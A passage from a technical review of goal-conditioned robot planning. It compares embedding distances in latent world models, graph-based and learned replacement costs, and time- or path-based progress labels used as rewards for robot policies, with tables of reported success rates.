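- Most of what changes in the image is what the goal is about, whether that is the robot's own body or an object as large as the cloth.
- The camera, lighting and background stay as they are in the goal image, and only one arrangement counts as success.
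- The starting scene overlaps the goal image enough that each useful action makes the two more alike.

An engineer can check the first condition before training with Sakib and colleagues' measurement. If misplacing only the arm changes the distance more than misplacing only the object, the robot gets more reward for placing its arm than for finishing the task. This isn't a problem when the goal concerns only the arm. The planner in *DUET-DINO* (2026), which uses a world model with two camera views, brought the robot's hand to its goal position in 92 of 100 runs.

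The third condition is the strictest. In a medium-sized maze, the agent moves itself directly and there are no objects, so the first condition holds. Yet a planner using embedding distance reached goals 200 steps away only 13% of the time. When Sakib and colleagues gave it a series of nearby targets taken from recorded routes, its success rate rose to 85%.

Nearby targets can work even when the arm dominates the distance. A planner that used the simulator's exact physics solved none of 72 object episodes in Meta-World when its target was the final goal image. It solved 65 when Sakib and colleagues kept the same embedding distance but replaced the goal image with a frame 20 steps ahead in a recorded demonstration of the same episode. The distance still mostly rewarded matching the arm, but the arm in the recording was moving the object, so copying its position moved the object too. This result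 is an upper limit on what nearby targets can do, because a robot doesn't normally have a demonstration of the exact task.

How near the target has to be depends on how far ahead the planner looks. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested a planner that looked five steps ahead on 16 Meta-World tasks. The planner used the real simulator to forecast outcomes and scored them by the true distances of the hand and objects from their target positions. It succeeded 92% of the time when targets were five steps ahead and 41% of the time when they were 20 steps ahead. Expert demonstrations of the full tasks took 16 to 53 steps. A better image encoder can't remove this limit, since the planner already knew the true positions. The limit is less strict for a trained policy such as LEXA's, which learns to estimate rewards beyond the steps it imagines.

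*FOUNDER* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a newer world model to repeat LEXA's comparison and found a different pattern. Its agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and turns a written instruction into a goal state inside the world model. The reward is either the cosine similarity to that state or minus the predicted number of steps to it. Its results are averaged below by type of task, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is an expert.

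| Tasks | Cosine distance | Temporal distance |
|---|---|---|
| Standing (4 robots) | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Walking (3 robots) | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Running (4 robots) | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Flipping (3 robots) | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Kitchen (5 tasks) | 0.80 | 0.78 |

By this rule, cosine distance should have suited walking and running, since the robot's body is the main thing that moves. Cosine distance failed because these goals are movements, which a single state can't fully describe. Wang and colleagues saw agents that were supposed to run match the look of running while staying still. The rule therefore also has to require that the goal is a state in which the robot can come to rest, as LEXA's poses were.

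For standing, cosine and temporal distance performed almost equally well on three of the four robots, and temporal distance did much better on the fourth. Cosine distance's advantage on LEXA's poses didn't reappear, possibly because Wang and colleagues trained the step-counting network before the policy, whereas LEXA had to learn both at once.

The kitchen result is harder to reconcile with LEXA's. The rule predicts that cosine distance will fail there, but overall it did about as well as temporal distance. It was better at turning on a burner (1.00, compared with 0.60) and worse at moving a kettle (0.05, compared with 0.33). The recordings may explain this, because some came from agents trained on particular tasks and so probably showed objects moving as intended, while LEXA had to discover how to move them. Wang and colleagues didn't vary the recordings in this comparison, so it is unclear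 how much of LEXA's gap in the kitchen came from the distance and how much from the difficulty of finding the right behaviour.

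## Whether an accurate world model gives a usable distance to the goal

Many recent planners forecast embeddings instead of images. They score each plan by the distance between the embedding they forecast for it and the embedding of the goal image. Such a planner can fail because its forecast is wrong, or because a correct forecast gets a misleading score. In 2026, several groups measured the second problem separately and found that the distance can send a planner the wrong way even when every forecast is exact.

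### One embedding for every goal

In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue that this design is more general than a policy, which must learn in advance how to solve every task it will meet. A world model only has to learn what actions do, and the robot can work out how to reach a goal once given one. Training uses existing recordings, with no rewards or expert demonstrations, and setting a new goal takes only a new image. Zhou and colleagues keep the pretrained DINOv2 encoder fixed because they expect general knowledge of images to carry over to new environments.

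The search works like MBOLD's, with the planner refining its best action sequences over several rounds. Here, though, the world model forecasts the embedding $\hat z_H$ to which each sequence leads after $H$ steps, and the cost is its squared distance from the goal image's embedding $z_g$:

$$C = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2.$$

The robot executes some or all of the best sequence, takes a new picture and plans again.

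*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) introduces LeWM, a world model that learns its own encoder. An encoder trained only to make prediction easy could give every image the same embedding, so a second loss term pushes the embeddings towards a standard normal distribution. The planner draws 300 action sequences per round, keeps 30, and plans 25 time steps ahead. LeWM describes an image with 192 numbers, while DINO-WM keeps a separate vector for each patch of the image. LeWM therefore plans about 48 times faster, in under a second. It beat DINO-WM at pushing a block and at moving a two-jointed arm, and did slightly worse at moving a cube.

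The strongest evidence from real robots comes from *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which adds a predictor trained on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to an encoder trained on general video. The recordings had no rewards and no labels for the task or its success. The planner minimizes the L1 distance between two embeddings, which is the sum of their absolute differences. The developers tested it with one uncalibrated camera on arms in two labs that were absent from the recordings, and compared it with Octo, an imitation policy that also accepts goal images. The table averages ten trials in each lab.

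| Task | Planner | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a place | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

In one reaching task, the cost varied smoothly with the robot's next action. The lowest-cost action was in the right direction but only about half as large as the correct one. Planning took 16 seconds per action. With a video-generating world model instead, planning took four minutes per action, and the robot never completed a pick-and-place task.

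For picking and placing, however, the planner received two extra goal images. The first showed the hand gripping the object, and the second showed the object near its destination. The planner pursued each image for a fixed number of time steps before switching to the next, so the distance only had to rank outcomes on the way to the next image. The developers acknowledge that picking and placing without these images would require planning further ahead. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

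### Exact forecasts and opposite rankings

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove that accurate forecasts alone cannot guarantee a useful distance. Let $E$ be the encoder, $h$ the world model and $T(s,a)$ the true next state. The world model is exact if

$$h(E(s),a) = E(T(s,a))$$

for every state and action. Now change every embedding by an invertible matrix $A$:

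$$E_A(s) = A\,E(s), \qquad h_A(z,a) = A\,h(A^{-1}z,\,a).$$

The new world model undoes the change, makes the old forecast and applies the change again. Therefore

$$h_A(E_A(s),a) = A\,h(E(s),a) = A\,E(T(s,a)) = E_A(T(s,a)),$$

and the new model is exact too, over any number of steps.

Stretching an axis of the embedding, however, can change which goal is nearer. Suppose the displacement from the current embedding is (1, 0) to one goal and (0, 2) to another. The distances are 1 and 2, so the first goal is nearer. Stretching the first axis by 3 changes the distances to 3 and 2, so the second goal is nearer. The gap grows without limit as the stretch increases. A planner usually compares two predicted end states against a fixed goal, but the same argument applies because the distances depend only on the displacements.

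The reversal can happen only if the displacements point in different directions. Displacements of (1, 0) and (2, 0) point in the same direction, so the second would stay twice as long as the first under any such change.

Sommer and Schilling stress that embedding distance may still be a good cost function. The theorem shows only that we can't tell from forecasting accuracy whether it is. Actual training methods also restrict the embeddings more than the theorem assumes. DINO-WM's encoder is fixed, so training can't stretch its embeddings. LeWM's second loss term would penalise the stretch in the example, since the embeddings would no longer spread equally in all directions. But it would still allow a twist that rotates each embedding by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin, which also changes the distances between embeddings. Neither restriction is related to the number of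 steps between two states.

*Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) describes a different gap between prediction and control, in which an embedding holds enough information to predict future observations but lacks distinctions that matter for choosing actions. In Sommer and Schilling's theorem, by contrast, both versions of the embedding hold the same information. Tests of trained models suggest that the information is often present but the distance does not reflect it.

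### Where the distance stops rising

Most of these tests use TwoRoom, a simulated task in which a dot must go through a doorway to reach the other room. It looks like the easiest of the four tasks used to test LeWM, but Maes and colleagues found that LeWM did worse on it than the two world models they compared it with. A linear readout recovered the dot's position from LeWM's embeddings almost perfectly, so missing information wasn't the cause.

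You et al. placed the dot at every free position on a fine grid and compared LeWM's embedding distance to the goal with the length of the shortest walkable route. For one goal, the two had a rank correlation of 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal, but −0.17 over the whole map. Some regions far from the goal had a smaller embedding distance than their surroundings, and in every failed attempt the dot got stuck in one region. The planner succeeded 91% of the time when the goal was 25 steps ahead, 66% at 50 steps and 27% at 75.

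Another test replaced LeWM's forecasts with exact outcomes from the simulator. On TwoRoom, success fell by 5 to 8 percentage points, which suggests that poor forecasts had not caused the failures there. On the cube task, exact outcomes raised success from 44% to 56% for goals 25 steps ahead. With the learned forecasts, quadrupling the number of candidate plans raised success by at most 3.2 points on any of LeWM's four tasks.

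*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) found the same problem in a separately trained copy of LeWM, using 7,140 pairs of positions in TwoRoom.

| True distance between positions | Mean embedding distance |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 20–40 | 18.5 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Beyond about 40 units, the embedding distance hardly distinguishes near from far. Beyond about 120, it falls slightly, so a planner can reduce it by moving away from the goal. Of 37 failed attempts at distant goals, 26 ended farther from the goal than they began. Yet a linear readout recovered the dot's position with an average error of 1.7 units. The forecasts were also good well beyond the planner's 25-step horizon. At 75 steps, their error was 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

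The weights that LeWM's developers released have the same flaw. Singh compared four trained models, three of which have a reported forecast error. The least accurate of these three reached 80% of distant goals, the most accurate 26%, and the one in between 14%. Singh argues that models with more accurate forecasts were worse at reaching distant goals, but these results show only that accuracy didn't predict planning success, with little sign that it does harm. The rank correlation between embedding distance and true distance did order all four models correctly by planning success. The models also differed in several training settings, and each comes from a single training run.

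Singh also compared pairs of positions in the same room with pairs on opposite sides of the wall, matched for straight-line distance. The squared embedding distance was on average 4% smaller across the wall, although the dot has to go round through the doorway. The problem also occurs outside LeWM. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) used the general-purpose image encoder I-JEPA in DotWall, a similar two-room task. When the wall blocked the straight line to the goal, the planner succeeded in 4 of 23 attempts.

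### Scoring plans by the route to the goal

You and colleagues keep LeWM's embeddings and measure distance along a chain of recorded images. They encode a random sample of the training images and connect two of them if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. Each link is as long as the embedding distance between its ends. A shortest-path algorithm then computes the length $D_{ij}$ of the best chain between every pair of images $v_i$ and $v_j$. To score a plan, the planner attaches its predicted end $q$ and the goal embedding $g$ to their four nearest images and takes the shortest total:

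$$C(q,g) = \min_{i,j}\big[\lVert q - v_i\rVert + D_{ij} + \lVert v_j - g\rVert\big].$$

If $q$ and $g$ are already close neighbours, the planner uses the plain distance between them.

The method relies on embedding distance only over short ranges, where it is dependable. No recording shows the dot inside the wall, so a chain between the rooms should lead through the doorway, unless the encoder places the two sides of the wall close together. The method needs no further training and slows planning by at most 7%. When You and colleagues kept the graph but replaced $D_{ij}$ with the straight embedding distance between the same images, most of the benefit disappeared. So the gain comes from following the chain, not just from staying near familiar images.

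The graph only scores plans that the planner has already proposed, whereas the one in *Search on the Replay Buffer* links images by a learned number of steps and supplies intermediate goals.

Other fixes learn a distance measure from experience. Singh trained a small network to predict how many frames separate two recorded embeddings, much as Li and colleagues did on the same task. For positions the same straight-line distance apart, its predictions were on average 24% higher when the wall lay between them than when they were in the same room. Singh also tried the straight-line distance between positions read out from the embeddings, which is simpler but ignores the wall. On goals 100 steps ahead, the planner succeeded 26% of the time with embedding distance, 88% with the distance between read-out positions and 98% with the predicted number of frames.

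On the released LeWM weights, the order of the two replacements reversed, with the readout reaching 70% and the step predictor 34%, compared with 14% for embedding distance. The step predictor was trained on embeddings of real images, but the planner applied it to embeddings forecast by the world model, and the released model's forecasts were less accurate. The predictor's error was 74% higher on forecast embeddings than on real ones. Training it on both kinds cut the difference to 11%, and the 34% result includes this correction. A learned cost can therefore depend more on forecasting accuracy than a simple one does.

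Sommer and Schilling train a critic, a network that estimates the remaining steps to a goal, using bootstrapping and recordings with hindsight relabelling. Its estimate from one state to another can differ from its estimate for the reverse direction. They tested the critic with the same search as before and with a new planner that learns to revise a plan from the critic's output.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos start from the observation that the raw cost often works near the goal. They add a small network, the adapter, which transforms the predicted embedding and the goal embedding before the planner compares them. At first it changes nothing. The planner practises from starting positions close to each goal, and the adapter learns from the images recorded on the way. Practice then moves to starting positions farther out, using the improved cost. If $e$ is an earlier image of a successful attempt,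 $l$ a later one and $m$ a margin, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\ m + c(l,g) - c(e,g)\big).$$

The loss is zero when the later image's cost $c$ is lower than the earlier image's by at least the margin $m$. With a margin of 1, costs of 5 for the earlier image and 3 for the later one give no loss, while two costs of 5 give a loss of 1. The loss also includes images from failed attempts, ranked by how close they come to successful routes.

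The table shows success rates with the same search method before and after each replacement. Reacher is the two-jointed arm, here with a strict tolerance. The studies used different goals and time limits, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Replacement | Task | Embedding distance | Replacement cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | TwoRoom, 75 steps | 27% | 95% |
| Graph | Cube, 100 steps | 35% | 51% |
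| Graph | Push-T, 100 steps | 13% | 28% |
| Step predictor | TwoRoom, 100 steps | 26% | 98% |
| Critic | TwoRoom, 100 steps | 13% | 73% |
| Critic | Cube, 100 steps | 58% | 78% |
| Critic | Reacher, 25 steps | 80% | 63% |
| Adapter | DotWall | 54% | 98% |

The adapter helps most where a wall forces a detour. With it, the planner succeeded in 22 of the 23 DotWall attempts where the straight line was blocked, up from 4. The gains on Cube and Push-T are smaller. Sommer and Schilling's Cube scores also need a correction, because a robot that did nothing passed in 45% of the Cube cases.

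On Reacher, the critic made the search worse. Only the arm has to move in this task, as in the pose tasks where LEXA did better with cosine distance than with predicted steps. But Sommer and Schilling's learned planner reached 95% with the same critic, so the critic's estimates were evidently good enough to solve the task, and the standard search used them poorly.

The critic's benefit also depends on the world model. With PLDM, which also learns its own encoder, the critic made little difference on TwoRoom goals 100 steps away (49%, compared with 52% for embedding distance).

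The adapter requires a way to tell when an attempt has succeeded and a way to start the agent near the goal. Starting positions are easy to cover for a dot with two coordinates, but their number grows rapidly with several objects on a table. Some of what the adapter learned carried over to new surroundings. Mylonas and Spyropoulos moved the wall and the doorway without retraining it, then compared pairs of positions across the wall from the goal. The raw cost ranked 48.5% of pairs correctly, about the same as guessing, while the adapted cost ranked 77.1% correctly.

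None of the graph's links has a direction, so the graph can't represent an action that is hard to undo. Yuan and colleagues learn a distance with a directed part on top of LeWM's embeddings:

$$d(s,g) = \alpha\Big[\lVert S(s)-S(g)\rVert + \max_j \max\big(0,\ A_j(g)-A_j(s)\big)\Big].$$

Here $S$ and the $A_j$ are learned functions of the embeddings, and $\alpha$ sets the scale. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1, the symmetric part is 4, and the only $A_j$ is 0 at the start and 3 at the goal. The distance to the goal is then 7, and the distance back is 4.

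On held-out Push-T recordings, the distance back was longer than the distance forward for 93% of pairs, compared with 58% on TwoRoom, where the dot can move back. Yuan and colleagues use the distance to train a policy rather than to score plans. Adding the learned representation and weighting recorded actions by their progress raised plain imitation's success rate from 68% to 100% on Reacher, and by 5 to 9 points on LeWM's other three tasks. They made both changes at once, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of direction.

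### When the right order is enough

Wu, Fan and Zhang (2026), in *Order-Consistent Latent Geometry for Reliable Short-Horizon Planning in World Models*, argue that a planner doesn't need embedding distance to equal the number of steps. Equality would force the embeddings along every shortest route onto a straight line, which is unrealistic where routes bend or branch. The planner only needs progress along the route never to look like a step backwards. If $\eta(t)$ is the embedding at time $t$ on a shortest route, this means

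$$\lVert \eta(t)-\eta(r)\rVert \le \lVert \eta(s)-\eta(r)\rVert \quad\text{for all } s<t<r.$$

A route can curve and still meet this condition, but a sharp turn breaks it. Suppose two corridors meet at a junction, and their embeddings form straight lines at an angle $\theta$. The agent is at distance $r$ from the junction in one corridor, and the goal is at distance $b$ in the other. The squared embedding distance is

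$$r^2 + b^2 - 2rb\cos\theta.$$

The agent has to go to the junction first, which lowers $r$. This also lowers the distance as long as $r > b\cos\theta$. If the angle is less than 90 degrees and $r < b\cos\theta$, the distance rises with every correct step toward the junction.

At an angle of 60 degrees, with $b = 1$ and $r = 0.3$, the squared distance is 0.79. The correct move, towards the junction to $r = 0.1$, raises it to 0.91, while backing away to $r = 0.5$ lowers it to 0.75. At 90 degrees, the same correct move lowers it from 1.09 to 1.01.

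Wu and colleagues tested this on a star with six branches, using a planner with exact forecasts. When the branches lay in a plane, 60 degrees apart, a planner that looked a short way ahead reached 60.0% of goals. Looking six times as far ahead raised this to 79.6%. Adding a third coordinate that was always zero did not change the results. When they used the third dimension to put all branches at least 90 degrees apart, the planner reached every goal.

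In $D$ dimensions, at most $2D$ branches can be this far apart. LeWM has 192 dimensions, enough for up to 384 branches at one junction. TwoRoom has a single doorway, so the number of dimensions is unlikely to be what limits LeWM there.

The condition helps explain why the same kind of distance can look both good and bad. In most tests, Maes and colleagues placed the goal 25 steps ahead, which is as far as their planner looks. *V-JEPA 2* used intermediate images for the longer task. In both cases, the distance mostly had to rank outcomes near the target. Singh's comparison also suggests that ranking outcomes correctly matters more than exact values. The step predictor correlated less strongly with straight-line distance than the position readout did (0.82 against 0.99), but it led to better plans on the copy with accurate forecasts because it accounted for the wall.

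But the condition covers only progress along one route. A planner also compares plans that lead to unrelated places, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that the condition makes those comparisons correct. The false low-cost regions that You and colleagues describe are errors in this kind of comparison.

Contact with objects can disturb the order even over very short distances. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks almost the same as one that holds it, but only the second can lift the cube. If the encoder gives the two scenes neighbouring embeddings, a graph built from neighbours connects them directly. You et al. suggest this as a reason their method still fell short with exact forecasts. With those forecasts, it reached goals 100 steps ahead 74% of the time on Cube and 36% on Push-T.

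## Steps remaining as a reward for large robot models

Hartikainen and colleagues trained a step-count network from scratch for one robot hand and one valve. Recent systems start from a vision-language model, a large network already trained on images and text from the web, and train it to predict how many steps remain in recordings of many tasks. The goal is usually a written instruction, such as "move the blue moon to the red pentagon", sometimes with a goal image. If there is no goal image, the robot has no pictured arm to match.

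### Robots that score their own practice

Ghasemipour and colleagues fine-tuned PaLI, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on recordings of people operating robots. Given a camera image $o$ and an instruction $g$, the model learned to predict the person's action and the number of steps $k$ until the task was done. The loss for the steps is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(k\,|\,o,g)\big].$$

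DDL's regression outputs a single number, whereas this model gives a probability to each possible number of steps. The distance is the mean of that distribution,

$$d(o,g) = \sum_k k\,p(k\,|\,o,g),$$

and the reward is the decrease in $d$ from one step to the next.

During practice, a frozen copy of the model computes the rewards while another copy acts and learns. An attempt ends when $d$ falls to a very small number of steps, when time runs out, or when the human operator stops it. Without the threshold on $d$, much of the data would show the robot sitting idle after finishing the task. This threshold detected success more reliably than a classifier trained for the purpose. After each batch of attempts, the learning algorithm changes the probability of each action in proportion to the discounted rewards that followed it, so it needs no bootstrapping.

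The predicted distribution over remaining steps shows why the reward reacts to mistakes. In a simulated task, one arm holds a socket and the other pushes a peg into it. Just before insertion, the model put nearly all the probability on a few remaining steps. When the gripper let go of the peg too early, the distribution spread out within one frame and had several peaks, because the robot might recover quickly or slowly. If recovery takes 10 steps in half of the similar recordings and 60 in the other half, the mean is 35. If $d$ was 5 before the slip, it therefore rises by 30, and the action that dropped the peg earns −30. In another attempt, the distribution widened as soon as the socket began to slip, although the movement was barely visible and only one wrist camera showed it.

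The reward uses only the mean, so a slipping peg with these odds scores the same as a secure grasp that is exactly 35 steps from the goal.

### The value function of the people in the recordings

Let $\mu$ be the policy of the people who made the recordings. If every step before the goal costs 1 and there is no discounting, the value of a state under $\mu$ is minus the expected number of remaining steps:

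$$V^\mu(o,g) = -d(o,g), \qquad r = V^\mu(o_{t+1},g) - V^\mu(o_t,g).$$

The robot earns a reward for reaching states from which the human demonstrators would finish sooner. It can outperform them by choosing the best of their routes at each point. With a discount factor near 0, it picks the action that most reduces the demonstrators' remaining time. With a discount factor near 1, it favours whole trajectories through states where they did well, which also keeps it close to situations the recordings cover.

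Ghasemipour and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated point moving to a goal, using recordings of a controller that always visited five waypoints first. A policy trained to imitate the recordings copied the detours, but practice with the learned reward quickly brought its routes close to optimal. The learned distance stays fixed during practice, so it keeps estimating the steps the original controller would need, whereas DDL would retrain its distance as the policy improved.

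On real robots, practice raised success substantially:

| Task | Before | After | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing blocks to other blocks | 62–63% | 87–88% | about 20 hours on 3 or 4 robots |
| Pushing an artificial banana | 63% | 85% | about 8 hours on 2 robots |

The block result held whether the model had started from 20% or 80% of the available demonstrations, and practice added only about 3% to the number of block-to-block episodes. One person watched all the robots and stepped in if a block fell off the table or a robot's blocks had not been shuffled for five minutes. The demonstrations contained no bananas, so the second task tested whether the reward carried over to a new object. The policy learned to push the banana at its middle or its tips, which stopped it from spinning.

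In simulation, practice that added 10% to the robot time raised success from 45% to 75%, while collecting eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%. Ghasemipour and colleagues also compared reward models while keeping the starting policy fixed. A reward model trained from random weights gave erratic results and hardly helped when there were few demonstrations. Rewards from PaLI trained on 20% of the demonstrations led to better policies than rewards from a model that was trained on 80% but had separately pretrained vision and language parts. Much of the reward's quality therefore came from pretraining on images and text together.

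In the peg task, the cameras couldn't show whether the peg had reached the bottom of the socket, so the simulator added a small reward for true success. Demonstrations also rarely include the failures that occur when a robot practises, or ways to recover from them. Success rates sometimes peaked and then fell as practice continued.

### Fractions, seconds, returns and subtasks

Other reward models label the same recordings differently. The simplest label is the elapsed fraction, $t/T$ for a frame at time $t$ in a recording of length $T$. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, took eleven evenly spaced frames from each recording, labelled them 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1, and trained a vision-language model to predict the label. Its predictions on single frames were off by 0.302 on average. If the test frames were spread evenly over the eleven labels, always predicting 0.5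 would have given an average error of only 0.273. Even so, using the model's predictions as a level reward improved an imitation policy on simulated tasks absent from the training data.

In *RynnValue*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead predict the seconds left until the task is complete. They object that the elapsed fraction gives only a position within one recording, so the halfway points of a ten-second task and a ten-minute task get the same label, though far more work remains in the second. Their labels need only timestamps and a cutoff marking when the task was done, since recordings often continue afterwards. This let them train on over 7,000 hours of video from robots, simulators and people.

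RynnValue takes eight frames at once. If they are in order and evenly spaced, the model can predict a smooth decline without using their content. Huang and colleagues therefore sampled frames at irregular times, often shuffled them, and prevented the prediction for one frame from using the predictions for others. They used a rank correlation to measure how well the model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts. RynnValue scored 0.704, but only 0.159 when trained without shuffling. A version of Robometer, another reward model, trained only on elapsed fractions scored 0.292, so switching from fractions to seconds doesn't explain the improvement by itself.

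They also trained policies for four tasks on a real two-armed robot, such as moving a steak from a pan to a plate with a spatula. Every policy received −1 per step until a person confirmed success. Two of the three rewards added a shaping term based on a model's predictions. These experiments used the full Robometer, which also learns from comparisons of whole attempts.

| Reward | Learning from recordings | Learning by practice |
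|---|---|---|
| −1 per step only | 22.5% | 48.8% |
| With Robometer | 63.8% | 52.5% |
| With RynnValue | 82.5% | 72.5% |

These are averages over 20 trials per task. The two columns aren't comparable because their experiments used different starting policies and object positions. RynnValue did less well as a filter for demonstrations. Removing the segments it rated poorly raised average success from 35.0% to 42.5%, but success at putting a box in a drawer fell from 40% to 0%. Huang and colleagues suspect that their external cameras couldn't show whether the grip was stable and the box lined up with the drawer, so the filter discarded useful segments.

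Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained the value function behind the robot policy $\pi^*_{0.6}$ to predict a return equal to minus the number of steps left until success, divided by the maximum length of the task. The value therefore rises from near −1 to 0 at completion. The function learns from human demonstrations and later also from the robot's own attempts, which people label as successes or failures. Like DDL's regression, it averages over the behaviour in the data. Amin and colleagues accept that a bootstrapped estimate could be better in principle, but found theirs simple and highly reliable.

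They don't use the decrease in steps as a reward. For each stretch of $N$ steps, they calculate the advantage, which in units of steps is

$$A = \big[d(o_t) - d(o_{t+N})\big] - N.$$

If ten steps reduce the predicted number of remaining steps from 100 to 85, the advantage is 5. If the prediction stays at 100, the advantage is −10. The policy trains on all the data, with a text input that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative, and then acts with the input set to positive. The version published in 2026 shows negative advantages when an arm crumpled a shirt it had already folded and when the robot tipped over a water filter in a fridge. Physical Intelligence, the company that built the policy, gives the example of a robot that fails to insert an espresso machine's filter holder because it grasped the holder at the wrong angle much earlier. A drop in value at the grasp can identify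 the cause.

On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours without a break. The training also included human corrections during the robot's attempts, so these gains don't show the effect of the value function alone.

SARM, a stage-aware reward model from 2025, divides a task into labelled subtasks and gives each subtask a share of the progress scale equal to the average fraction of a recording that it takes up. Within a subtask, progress rises evenly with time. Each subtask therefore starts at the same progress score in every recording, however long the recording is. But if the model mistakes one subtask for another, its progress score is wrong too.

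### A ten-second hesitation

All four labels contain time. Suppose an operator inserts a peg in 30 seconds, and after 12 seconds the gripper is directly above the hole. A second recording is identical except that the operator hesitates there for 10 seconds, so it lasts 40. Assume that the maximum length of the task is 60 seconds, and that grasping the peg takes the first 10 seconds here but 40% of the time on average, so it counts for 40% of subtask progress. The same scene then gets these labels:

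| Label | No hesitation | Hesitation begins | Hesitation ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed fraction | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Seconds left | 18 | 28 | 18 |
| Step-count value | −0.30 | −0.47 | −0.30 |
| Subtask progress | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.64 |

The hesitation also changes the elapsed fraction in the rest of the recording. A frame six seconds before the end is labeled 0.80 without the hesitation and 0.85 with it. The seconds left are the same in both recordings after the hesitation, and subtask progress is unaffected during the grasp.

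A network given only the current image can't determine how long the gripper has been waiting. It predicts the average of the labels, about 23 seconds, throughout the hesitation, so waiting earns no reward. A network that is also given earlier frames can detect that the gripper has been still for a while, and may learn to predict one second less for each second of waiting. A robot rewarded for the decrease would then earn as much by hovering as by moving towards the hole. The advantage in $\pi^*_{0.6}$ subtracts the elapsed time, so the same hesitation would count as neutral, although it should count as a loss.

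### Whether time in a demonstration is progress

Time labels require no manual annotation, and later frames of a successful demonstration are usually closer to the goal. Averaging over many recordings can also correct for mistakes in individual ones. In every recording for the peg task, the number of remaining steps falls by one per step, even while a peg is dropping. Ghasemipour and colleagues' model nevertheless predicted more remaining steps after a drop, presumably because it had learned from other recordings how long it takes to recover a dropped peg.

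Averaging can't correct a delay that most operators share, such as slowing down above the hole. It also works poorly when there are few recordings or when mistakes are rare. The elapsed fraction also assigns reward to each stage by its duration, regardless of difficulty. If carrying the peg takes 20 seconds and inserting it takes 5, carrying accounts for 80% of the progress, though most attempts may fail at the insertion. The fraction also keeps rising while someone drops the peg and picks it up again.

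The time left to complete a task also depends on how fast the robot or person works. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that a slow but correct attempt has more time to go than a fast one in the same state.

### Shortest paths through a set of demonstrations

*Not All Actions Contribute Equally* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measures progress by distance instead of time. Its method, PRIME, builds a graph whose nodes are the frames of all the demonstrations. It links consecutive frames, and also frames from different demonstrations if the gripper is in nearly the same position and the camera images have similar features. A link's length is the distance the gripper moves, plus a smaller term for opening or closing its fingers. Each frame's label is the length of the shortest path from it to a successful final frame.

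In the example, the gripper doesn't move during the hesitation, so the label stays the same. If the operator drifts 2 cm to the side and back, the label rises by up to 2 cm and then falls. A detour counts against the operator if the graph contains a shorter route, even one that combines parts of several demonstrations.

The links between demonstrations have to be physically possible. Wang and colleagues tested this by moving a real robot arm between linked frames of 20 new recordings, and over 99.4% of the links worked. In the exceptions, a grasped object had rotated by less than 3 degrees.

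They then trained policies on noisy demonstrations, which included repeated insertion attempts. Each progress estimate determined how often training used each recorded action, and training was otherwise the same.

| Task | Plain imitation | Elapsed time | $\pi^*_{0.6}$ value function | SARM | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer, place object | 86.7% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Peg in hole | 33.3% | 16.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% | 73.3% |
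| Peg in hole, harder | 20.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 23.3% | 70.0% |
| Insert charger | 10.0% | 0.0% | 30.0% | 26.7% | 50.0% |

With 30 trials per entry, PRIME's lead over SARM on the easier peg could be due to chance, but its 40-point lead over the value function on the harder peg probably isn't. Even with expert demonstrations of the charger task, all seven other progress estimates did worse than plain imitation, which succeeded 46.7% of the time, compared with 66.7% for PRIME.

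These results apply to precise tasks with only 20 to 50 demonstrations each, which leaves little data to average over. Amin and colleagues first trained their value function on tens of thousands of hours of recordings and used a different method to train the policy with it, so the comparison provides little evidence about their full system.

Counting steps also did poorly inside the graph. When Wang and colleagues gave every link a length of 1, success on the harder peg task fell from 70.0% to 33.3%. The straight-line distance to the goal, without any graph, reached 56.7% on that task but only 33.3% on the drawer task, where PRIME reached 96.7%. But distance is also biased, because carrying a peg 30 cm through the air counts thirty times as much as pushing it 1 cm into the hole, which may be harder.

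PRIME's advantage was smaller when a simulated robot learned by practice. PRIME reached 67.4%, compared with 60.8% for time-based progress and 54.0% for a sparse reward. Its lead over time-based progress was about as large as the variation between training runs.

### Relations between events

A graph of demonstrations can't assign a distance to a failure that none of the demonstrations contains. In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore train on real failures, but without assigning each failed state an amount of progress. If a cup slips from the gripper and lands back on the table, nobody can say whether 20% or 35% of the task is done, but the task is clearly less complete than it was just before the drop.

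Their model keeps elapsed fractions for successful recordings without mishaps. In other recordings, annotators mark stalls, setbacks and recoveries, and the training compares the model's predictions at those times. For a setback followed by a recovery, let $p_a$ be the prediction before it, $p_r$ the prediction after the recovery, and $p_t$ a prediction in between. The loss is

$$\ell = \max\big(0,\ p_t - \min(p_a,p_r) + m\big)^2,$$

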